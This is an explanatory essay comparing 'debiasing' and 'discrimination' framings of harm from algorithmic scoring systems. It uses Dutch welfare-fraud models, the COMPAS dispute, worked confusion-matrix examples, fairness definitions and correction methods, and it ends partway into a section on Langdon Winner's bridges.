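# Whether debiasing or discrimination better describes the harms of algorithmic systems

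## Two ways of describing the same harm

Public agencies and companies use algorithmic systems, computer programs that score, rank or sort people, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a fraud inspector. Some of these systems treat certain groups worse than others. People who study them disagree about how to describe that harm, and their choice affects what they look for and what remedy they propose. Those who take the debiasing approach think the best way to find the harm is to measure differences between groups in a model's data or outputs, and the best way to reduce it is to correct those differences. Those who take the discrimination approach see the harm as part of how a society and its institutions subordinate certain groups, with technology as one means. Other critics find both approaches too narrow and ask whether an institution should be using the system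 at all.

An invented case shows the difference. A city has too few inspectors to check every welfare application for mistakes and false statements, so it buys a program that scores each application from 0 to 1, and inspectors investigate those with high scores. They can demand bank statements, summon applicants to the office and visit their homes. After a year the city learns that, among applicants who made no mistake, immigrants are more than twice as likely to be investigated as native-born applicants.

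Someone who takes the debiasing approach sees unequal error rates and tries to find where the inequality enters, in the data or in the model, and correct it. Someone who takes the discrimination approach sees a welfare office using a faster tool to police a group it already distrusted. They ask how the distrust arose, why the office looks for fraud in this way and what an investigation does to a family.

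Much of the support for describing these harms as discrimination comes from events in the Netherlands. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with a crude fraud scorecard for two decades. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the Dutch tax authorities used on childcare benefits. The authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters, which gave them a reason to seize as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct. Equalising the model's error rates would have left that incentive in place, though a more accurate model might have exposed fewer innocent families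 to it. Such profiling was still disputed in May 2026, when NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### How a risk score is built

Developers start with files on earlier investigations. They choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. They also choose features, the information about each applicant that the model will use to predict it. A learning algorithm then finds the combination of features that best matches the recorded outcomes, and the resulting model scores each new application. Finally, someone sets a threshold, and applications that score above it go to an inspector.

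Amsterdam built a model of this kind, documented in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained it on past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The model used 15 features, none of which was an applicant's gender or racial background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

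Each step involves a judgement. The developer has to define the target variable, and the right one is often not obvious, as the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) point out. "Investigation worthy" is a caseworker's opinion, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers were quicker to label immigrants suspicious, the model learns that habit from their records, and the usual tests will not expose it because developers check the model against the same records. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) likewise points out that a model trained on such "tainted examples" would seem to perform well.

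### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 native-born people and 100 immigrants apply, and that inspectors later check all 200 applications thoroughly, including those the program passed over. Each application then falls into one of the four cells of a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix.

| | Native-born | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, mistake found) | 12 | 24 |
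| False positives (flagged, no mistake) | 8 | 16 |
| False negatives (not flagged, mistake found) | 8 | 16 |
| True negatives (not flagged, no mistake) | 72 | 44 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |

Several measures follow from these counts. In the formulas, TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the four cells in the order above.

| Measure | Formula | Native-born | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group with a mistake | (TP + FN) / total | 20% | 40% |
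| Share of the group flagged | (TP + FP) / total | 20% | 40% |
| False discovery rate: among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share: among all members of the group, the share wrongly flagged | FP / total | 8% | 16% |
| False positive rate: among people without a mistake, the share wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 27% |

The city can accurately say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, because four in ten are wrong in each. An immigrant with a faultless application can just as accurately say that her risk of being investigated is 27 per cent, while her native-born neighbour's is 10 per cent. The program flags twice as many immigrants, so it wrongly flags 16 of the 60 immigrants with faultless applications, compared with 8 of the 80 native-born applicants with faultless ones.

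Another property, calibration, concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated if a given score, such as 0.7, corresponds to the same observed frequency of mistakes in every group.

Lighthouse Reports calls the choice of measure a question of values and context: an equal false discovery rate means that a flag means the same thing for everyone, while an equal false positive share spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. The available data also limits the choice. A city that investigates only flagged people can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not the false positive rate, because it does not know how many of the people it did not investigate had made a mistake.

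The two approaches first differ over the base rate. The table presents 20 and 40 per cent as facts about the two groups. A critic working from the discrimination approach would ask what causes these rates, for instance whether the forms are in a language many immigrants read poorly, or whether the rules on foreign property and family abroad give immigrants more chances to make mistakes. Thorough inspection would record such mistakes correctly but would not explain why they happened.

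### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing certain differences in treatment. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of a Romanian bar that in 2002 turned away several Roma men and pointed them to a sign announcing the policy. A rule can also discriminate directly without naming a group. Southern US states once used literacy tests that did not mention race, but officials adopted them to keep Black citizens from voting.

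Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, arises when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. A company in North Carolina used a written test to decide promotions, and almost all its Black employees failed to qualify. Nobody accused the company of intending that result. The Court ruled against the company because the test did not measure skills the jobs required, and the state had long given Black children a grossly inferior education. Legal systems differ on what counts as sufficient justification. The European Court of Human Rights looks for a legitimate aim and a reasonable proportion between means and aim, while Swedish law requires means that are appropriate and necessary.

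In the invented city, a model that uses ethnic origin as a feature could be a case of direct discrimination. A model that uses postcode could be a case of indirect discrimination, because postcode can serve as a proxy, a feature that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) explains that in the United States, race correlates so strongly with ZIP code that a developer can delete race from the data and leave its influence in place. If officials chose postcode in order to reach immigrants, the case would resemble the literacy tests.

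The older Stanford entry ties direct discrimination to the aim of disadvantaging a group, which poorly describes a developer who includes ethnic origin only because it improves the predictions. In *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter in the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the distinction depends only on whether a decision process refers explicitly to a sensitive attribute, and direct and indirect discrimination are the ends of a spectrum. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Discrimination*, describes a view on which motive matters, whether or not it is hostile. On that view, an employer who dismisses a woman because he expects her to take time off after a pregnancy discriminates by sex even if he bears women no ill will, and the developer's good intentions are likewise no defence.

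### Three meanings of "discrimination"

People use the word "discrimination" to mean at least three things. It can mean a statistical disparity, such as 27 per cent against 10. It can also mean a legal wrong, which requires a disparity or difference in treatment that fails a legal test. Or it can mean a social structure in which the rules of major institutions, such as property, schooling and employment, consistently and unjustly produce worse outcomes for certain groups. Under the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a pattern of disadvantage does not count as structural discrimination until someone has shown that it is unjust.

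Whether a pay gap at the ride-hailing company Uber counts as discrimination depends on how far back along the chain of causes the word should reach. A 2018 study by Cook and colleagues, some of them current or former Uber employees, found that women drivers earned 7 per cent less per active hour than men. The researchers traced the whole gap to where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they went, and concluded that neither passengers nor the matching algorithm discriminated. *A broader view of discrimination* accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion. Women avoided less safe districts that paid better. They also left the platform sooner and so gained less experience, and harassment by passengers may be one reason. The study did not investigate harassment, so that explanation remains a conjecture, but so does the assumption that women's departures had nothing to do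 with discrimination.

Some philosophers would use the word "discrimination" more narrowly. Iris Marion Young reserved it for intentional, explicit policies of exclusion or preference, and used "oppression" for the outcomes that social structures routinely generate. If Young is right, the discrimination approach has a misleading name, though its account of the harm could still be correct. The older Stanford entry replies that in both the Romanian bar case and *Griggs*, group membership explains why the disadvantage fell on those particular people. The explanation runs through the bartender's reasons in the first case and the history of North Carolina's schools in the second.

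"Bias" also has more than one meaning. Statisticians use it for the difference between an estimator's expected value and the true value, which implies no moral judgment. Lawyers and ethicists often mean prejudice or unjust treatment, and Edenberg and Wood argue that the confusion impedes efforts to deal with clear cases of discrimination. A vendor can call its model unbiased in the statistical sense and let the public take this to mean that the model doesn't treat people unjustly.

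### Harm and audit

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines harm. They follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests and a wrong is unjust treatment. For example, an applicant who loses money when her false statement comes to light is harmed, but if the investigation was fair, nobody has wronged her. The distinction also separates the question of who ends up worse off from the question of whether anyone owes them something for it.

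Some harms are easier to count than others. Edenberg and Wood use Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative harms, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, and representational harms, in which it reinforces a group's low standing. A stopped payment is an allocative harm, while a neighbourhood's reputation for fraud is a representational harm that no confusion matrix records.

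The term "audit" needs similar care. A bias audit is a statistical comparison of a system's outputs or errors across groups, like those in the tables above. A structural inquiry uses documents, interviews, and legal or historical analysis to examine a system's history, categories, institutions and effects on people's lives. An article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes research on Danish welfare-fraud algorithms that used what the researchers call a socio-technical approach, in three stages between May 2022 and April 2024. Social scientists also use the term "audit studies" for experiments that vary a detail, such as a name, to test whether people respond differently.

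### From biased systems to a critique of bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early and influential account of computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate". They sorted bias into three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears only in use. In the invented city, caseworkers' old suspicions would be pre-existing bias, and a model that went wrong because the mix of applicants had changed would show emergent bias. The scheme could accommodate both later approaches, although Hoffmann (2019) remarks in *Where fairness fails* that it did not necessarily address the particular histories of discrimination.

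Computer scientists were working on discrimination in data mining by 2008, and the subject grew rapidly over the next decade. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, singles out two publications from 2016. Barocas and Selbst analysed how design decisions, data definitions and proxies carry discrimination into algorithmic systems, and the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three commercial facial recognition products performed unequally by gender and skin tone. By then Arvind Narayanan had listed 21 definitions of fairness in a survey, and companies and universities were releasing software to measure and reduce bias.

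Criticism came almost at once. Safiya Noble argued in 2018 that search engines often reproduce racism and sexism, and Ruha Benjamin argued in 2019 that racial bias in technology is often built in rather than accidental. Peña Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, described technology as one technique of discrimination among many. Nissenbaum had already joined the critics in December 2018, when she and Powles objected in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that treating bias as a computational problem obscures its social causes. An essay from Santa Clara University soon replied that they had set up a false dilemma, since people can work on unfair decisions and broader questions at the same time.

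That answer is right about the division of labour, but it leaves several substantive disagreements. One is about what race and gender are. A bias audit has to treat them as entries in a column, while many who take the discrimination approach regard them as positions in a social hierarchy that such columns help to maintain. Another is about whether a correction made in the laboratory still works once officials apply the model to new people. A third is about evidence, because interviews with immigrants cannot establish how often a model is wrong about them, while the error rates that measure this do not explain why an office distrusts immigrants. The last is about legal remedies. A court can order a city to drop a feature or withdraw a model, but it is much less clear whom an applicant could sue over the social structure that made her look suspicious.

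## The case for measuring and correcting bias

Advocates of debiasing start with the parts of the problem that someone can check and change. In the invented city, nobody knows how many caseworkers distrust immigrants, but anyone with complete inspection records can count the immigrants whom the program flagged despite a faultless application. If the number is too high, the city can change the training data, the model or the threshold, and count again. Advocates claim that this would lead to fewer inspections of families who did nothing wrong, and that outsiders could verify the reduction. They don't have to claim that it would end discrimination in the city.

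Withholding race, sex or origin from a model, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", fails to make it fair because proxies such as postcode can reveal the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these proxies redundant encodings. Withholding the information can even do harm. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a college that predicts applicants' grades partly from their teachers' letters. Suppose teachers write less warmly about Black pupils than about equally able white ones. The model can correct for this only if it has access to race, which lets it learn from past records that Black students earned better grades than their letters suggested.

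So the debiasing approach needs data on group membership, at least for checking. It also needs a definition of what to check.

### Definitions of a fair model

Ferrara's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), divides the common definitions of fairness into group definitions, which compare rates between groups, and individual definitions, which compare one person with another. The main group definitions are statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration.

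A model satisfies statistical parity if it flags the same share of each group. The invented city's model fails because it flags 20 per cent of native-born applicants and 40 per cent of immigrants. Statistical parity suits hiring or admissions, where an institution may want or need to select people in equal proportions. But it doesn't constrain who gets selected within each group, so the city could satisfy it by investigating the 20 most suspicious native-born applicants and 20 immigrants drawn by lot. It also rules out a perfect model wherever base rates differ. A program that flagged every applicant with a mistake and nobody else would still flag 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other.

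Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds to avoid both problems. It requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so a perfect model always passes. The city's model misses 40 per cent of mistakes in both groups, but its false positive rates are 10 and 27 per cent, so it fails. Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who merit the good outcome. Among borrowers who would repay, for example, each group should have the same chance of getting a loan. In a welfare office, the good outcome is to be left alone, so equal opportunity would mean equal false positive rates.

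Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes calibration, which concerns the score itself, from predictive parity, which applies after someone has set a threshold for flagging people. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, to be equal across groups. A calibrated score can fail this test. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, everyone flagged in one group scored 0.6 and everyone flagged in the other scored 0.9. If the score is calibrated, the flags are right 60 per cent of the time in the first group and 90 per cent in the second.

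Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Its principle is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, and let d(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose two welfare applicants are at distance 0.1 because their incomes and paperwork are nearly alike. If one has a 30 per cent chance of an investigation, the other's chance must lie between 20 and 40 per cent, whatever their origins.

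The result then depends on d, the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues want this measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They concede that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their scheme. The invented city would have to decide, for instance, whether an immigrant who misread a badly translated question resembles a native-born applicant who made no mistake. If the city decides that they are far apart, it builds the language barrier into its measure. Dwork and colleagues also proved that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity only when the two groups, taken as a whole, are close together on the chosen measure.

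### The COMPAS dispute

These definitions became a public controversy in 2016. COMPAS, a Northpointe product, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

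The rates below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: among people who did not reoffend, share scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: among people who did reoffend, share scored 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
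| PPV: among people scored 5 or more, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a score of 5 or more, while white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score. Northpointe responded by comparing PPV. A score of 5 or more was right about six times in ten for both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants, so the company saw no bias against them. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, showed that the scores were well calibrated too.

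Some of the technical objections to ProPublica's work matter little. Critics thought the threshold was too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a threshold of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious mistake in how the journalists had assembled their data. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent, compared with a corrected rate of 36.2 per cent. It also distorted PPV, on which Northpointe's defence relied, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

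A deeper doubt is whether arrests are a sound target variable. Both sides used them to measure reoffending because nobody had a record of offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the Black defendants counted as reoffenders were no more dangerous than white defendants who were not, and neither side's percentages measure reoffending accurately.

### Why equal reliability produces unequal errors

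Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, and that no adjustment of COMPAS could have satisfied both. In her proof, p is a group's base rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of true cases the model misses) and FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of all the people flagged. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

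FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

N cancels out, so group size makes no difference. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal. The first factor, p / (1 − p), is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group must also have the higher false positive rate. The practical exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

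For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a model might have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
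| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In the formula, group A's rate is 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.30, and group B's is 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7, or about 0.13.

A developer who wants to close this gap has to accept worse performance on another measure. She could lower group A's false positive rate to 13 per cent and keep PPV at 0.7, but the model would then miss 70 per cent of the true cases in group A, up from 30. Or she could set both error rates at 30 per cent in both groups, but PPV in group B would then fall to 0.5, so half the flags there would be wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time for calibrated scores without a threshold.

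Unequal error rates can lead to longer sentences for one group. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives defendants rated low-risk the minimum penalty and those rated high-risk the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures and penalties of 12 and 24 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

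The theorem shows that people who want several good things cannot have all of them in full, which is a familiar situation in politics. It does not follow that fairness is meaningless, even though a vendor can always find a measure on which its product passes and a critic can always find one on which it fails. People can still argue about which measure matters most in a given case. If a high score leads to detention, a false positive deprives someone of their freedom, so there is a strong case for attending to the false positive rate. Other agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. There a false positive does an offender little harm, while a false negative leaves someone without support.

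*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) develops this reply. An employer can say that it hires "the most qualified applicant" without deciding what that means, but whoever builds a model has to specify the target, the inputs and the acceptable errors, and other people can then object to each choice. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a model lets people quantify a trade-off they could previously only guess at. This is a good answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it assumes that the choices become public, and a vendor can make these value judgments in private.

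The theorem also takes the base rates as given, and has no bearing on why they differ or whether someone could change them.

### Correcting the data, the training or the output

Developers can intervene before, during or after training, and Ferrara describes the familiar trade-offs between these options. Changes to the data work with almost any learning algorithm but can destroy legitimately useful patterns. Changes to the training usually give the best balance of accuracy and fairness but depend on the type of model. Changes to the output need few resources and work on a system already in use, but they can disrupt other properties of the model, such as calibration.

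Reweighing is a common way to change the data. It leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more. Each combination of group and label receives the weight

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it is in the data. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

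Suppose the invented city has 1,000 old files, 600 on native-born applicants and 400 on immigrants. Caseworkers marked 120 of the native-born applicants (20 per cent) and 160 of the immigrants (40 per cent) as worth investigating, or 28 per cent overall. The weight for the immigrants they marked is 0.4 × 0.28 / 0.16 = 0.7.

| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born, investigate | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
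| Native-born, do not investigate | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Immigrant, investigate | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |
| Immigrant, do not investigate | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |

After weighting, the label "investigate" applies to 168 of 600 native-born applicants and 112 of 400 immigrants, or 28 per cent of each. Training now penalises an error on a native-born "investigate" file more than an error on an immigrant one, so using features that merely indicate who is an immigrant does less to reduce the total penalty.

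Whether this is a correction depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect immigrants, reweighing offsets that habit, though it cannot identify which of the 160 files they misjudged. If immigrants did make more mistakes, because of the forms or for some other reason, the weighted data misdescribe the applicants, and the city has chosen as a matter of policy to disregard the difference. The formula gives the same weights in both cases. Equal shares in the training data do not guarantee equal shares in the model's output, so someone has to test the result, as Amsterdam did after reweighting the data for its welfare model.

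A developer who intervenes during training changes what the algorithm tries to minimise. Normally that is prediction error. She can add a penalty for unfairness, so that the algorithm minimises

error + λ × gap

where the gap might be the difference between two groups' false positive rates and λ (lambda) is a number she chooses. Say one candidate model has an error of 10 per cent and a gap of 17 points, and another has an error of 12 per cent and a gap of 5 points. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 0.117 and 0.125, and the less equal model wins. With λ at 0.5 they are 0.185 and 0.145, and the more equal one wins. No amount of data can tell her which λ is right, because it expresses how much accuracy she will trade for a smaller gap.

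The remaining option is to leave the model alone and change how its scores are used. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to do this with a separate threshold for each group. Among applicants with faultless files in the invented city, the original threshold wrongly flags 8 of 80 native-born applicants and 16 of 60 immigrants. If the city raises the threshold for immigrants until it flags only 6 of the 60, the false positive rate is 10 per cent in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity.

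The change has a drawback, as the identity above implies. At the higher threshold, the city might catch 18 of the 40 immigrants with mistakes in their applications, down from 24, while ten immigrants with faultless applications would avoid an investigation. The city would then find mistakes in 75 per cent of its investigations of immigrants and 60 per cent of its investigations of native-born applicants. A city council can debate whether sparing those ten people is worth missing six more mistakes.

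Equalised odds is harder to reach, because the false negative rates must match as well. The model still catches 60 per cent of native-born applicants' mistakes but only 45 per cent of immigrants'. One way to close the gap is to ignore the score for a randomly chosen 30 per cent of native-born applicants and flag one in ten of those at random. Their false positive rate stays at 10 per cent, and the share of their mistakes caught falls to 45 per cent. The city has equalised both error rates by making the program worse for native-born applicants, and no immigrant is better off. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an equalised-odds classifier must serve everyone as poorly as the group hardest to predict. They see this as an incentive to collect better data, but it is also a reason to settle for equal opportunity when better data aren't available.

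They tested the options on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan when the borrower's chance of avoiding default is above 82 per cent. The lender would earn most by setting a separate profit-maximising threshold for each racial group, and the table shows the share of that profit the lender would keep under four other rules.

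| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Among borrowers who would have repaid, Black borrowers were much less likely to qualify under a single threshold than white or Asian borrowers. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups, and a single threshold places the burden of that inaccuracy on creditworthy members of those groups. Equal opportunity shifts much of the burden to the lender, which, unlike the borrowers, can pay for better prediction. These results depend on assumptions about the lender and on old data, but they show how someone can estimate what each definition of fairness would cost a lender before choosing one.

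The law in some places restricts thresholds that depend on race or sex, so developers may look for an indirect correction, such as changing the training to let every group have the same threshold. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova argued in 2018 that such indirect corrections are usually a poor substitute. As *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) summarises their argument, openly treating groups differently reduces disparities more effectively and is easier to reason about.

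### Comparison with human deciders

A flawed model can still be better than the people who would otherwise decide. Kleinberg and colleagues support this with evidence about how poorly people know their own reasons. In classic experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but they kept denying this influence however the researchers asked. A recruiter spends about six seconds on a résumé, according to an eye-tracking study, and could hardly reconstruct afterwards what decided the outcome. A rejected applicant who sues therefore has to prove why they were rejected, which the recruiter may not know.

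An algorithmic decision leaves more to examine than a human one. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the algorithm that produces the scores, from the trainer, the algorithm that builds the screener from past data. People choose the outcome to predict, the candidate features, and the training data and procedure. The screener follows mechanically from these choices, so any unfairness the system adds must come from one of them. An investigator with full access can examine each choice separately.

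She can change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. She can also retrain the model from scratch on a different target variable, which nobody can do with a caseworker. In the invented city, she might replace the caseworkers' opinions with the results of thorough inspections. If the gap between immigrants and native-born applicants shrank sharply, she would have good evidence that the opinions were a large part of the problem. She can also train her own model on the same data. If hers is much more accurate, the original developer may have built a poor model, by accident or on purpose.

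This works only if the developer has kept the data and records and must hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The argument from inspectability therefore supports disclosure laws as much as it supports algorithms. Northpointe, for example, derived its COMPAS scores from 137 questions and told ProPublica in general terms what went into the formula, but kept the calculations secret. ProPublica could measure the disparity from the outside, but it couldn't change an answer and rerun the score, or find out which of the developers' choices had caused the disparity.

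Algorithms can perform much better than human decision-makers. A study of pre-trial release in New York, summarised by Kleinberg and colleagues, found that an algorithm distinguished high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. By detaining only those at highest risk, the courts could in principle jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people would have gained most, since they made up nine in ten of the jail population. The estimate assumes that courts would follow the algorithm's ranking. It also has to overcome what Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem, because the records show what defendants did only if they were released.

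Human discretion can also undo a well-meant rule. Some American states and cities have barred employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Research cited by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that employers then became less willing to hire Black applicants, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. This supports the point that withholding information from biased decision-makers does not make them fair.

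For the invented city, this means comparing the program with caseworkers who choose files by hand. If caseworkers would wrongly investigate 35 per cent of immigrants with faultless applications, a program that wrongly investigates 27 per cent is an improvement. But if the city could also draw files at random, or rewrite its forms so that fewer people make mistakes, the comparison is incomplete without those options.

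### Metrics as diagnostics

Many people who use fairness metrics are more cautious than the term "debiasing" suggests. In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat error rates as meaningful evidence but reject engineering a system until it passes a fairness test. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) restates their position that all such metrics are "at best diagnostics", not constraints to satisfy.

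If the invented city treats equality as a constraint, it adjusts the thresholds until its two figures, 10 and 27 per cent, match, and stops there. If it treats the gap as a diagnostic, it looks for the cause. Caseworkers' old suspicions may have shaped the labels, in which case the city needs new labels. Or immigrants may make more mistakes because of the forms, in which case it needs a translator. In the second case, adjusting the thresholds would spare some families an investigation but leave them struggling with the same forms.

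Hardt, Price and Srebro gave a mathematical reason for this caution in the paper that introduced equalised odds. They describe two lenders. One uses the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only by indicating the applicant's ethnic group. The other uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs between groups. Most people would object more strongly to the first lender. Yet the two cases can produce the same statistics for scores, repayments and group membership, so an auditor cannot tell them apart from those three variables alone and has to know what the features mean. Hardt and colleagues therefore offered their criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

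A metric can also lose its value once people treat it as a target. Abebe and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under this rule, selecting one group at less than 80 per cent of another's rate is strong evidence of disparate impact. Regulators meant it as a rough guide for spotting trouble, but some practitioners now build hiring tools to meet the 80 per cent mark and pay less attention to other forms of discrimination.

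Measuring bias does not commit anyone to a technical fix. Such measurements have served both people who wanted to improve facial recognition and people who opposed its use altogether. After Buolamwini and Gebru measured the errors of commercial facial recognition products, Microsoft and IBM reported that they had made theirs more accurate for women and people with darker skin. Further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict or ban facial recognition in certain settings.

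Recent technical work has made the diagnoses more reliable. Ferrara criticises the usual practice of comparing one number per group with a fixed limit, because small groups produce large gaps by chance. Suppose an auditor finds that the city wrongly flagged 3 of 12 faultless applications from older immigrant women, or 25 per cent. If their true risk of being wrongly flagged were 10 per cent, the same as for native-born applicants, a result at least that high would still occur about one time in nine. With 30 of 120, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Ferrara and his co-authors replace the fixed limit with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group, and they identify cases where the data are too thin to support a finding of unfairness. In those cases, the absence of a finding does not show that the system is fair.

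Another method in Ferrara's thesis detects unequal treatment that equal outcomes can hide. A model might raise immigrants' scores because of their postcodes and lower them because of their family size, so that the two effects cancel and both groups are flagged at the same rate. The researchers first calculate how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then train a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently.

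Narayanan, who has since moved away from the field, counts only a few cases that people could both understand as a discriminatory algorithm and adequately fix. His examples, which fit that description to varying degrees, include Facebook changing its advertising system, Amazon scrapping a résumé screener with a gender bias, and a British police force revising a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He writes that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

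## The case for starting from discrimination

People who take the discrimination approach ask what a system is for and whom it serves before they ask how often it is wrong. In the invented city, they would ask why the council paid for software to find applicants' mistakes rather than for help with the forms. The approach draws heavily on the philosophy and sociology of technology, where scholars have long studied how designers' assumptions about people shape ordinary objects.

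### Objects that fit some people better than others

In a 1980 article, Langdon Winner described low bridges that Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, had built on the routes to certain beaches. Buses could not pass under them, so the beaches were hard to reach for people without cars, who were more often poor or Black. Scholars have since disputed whether Moses intended this.

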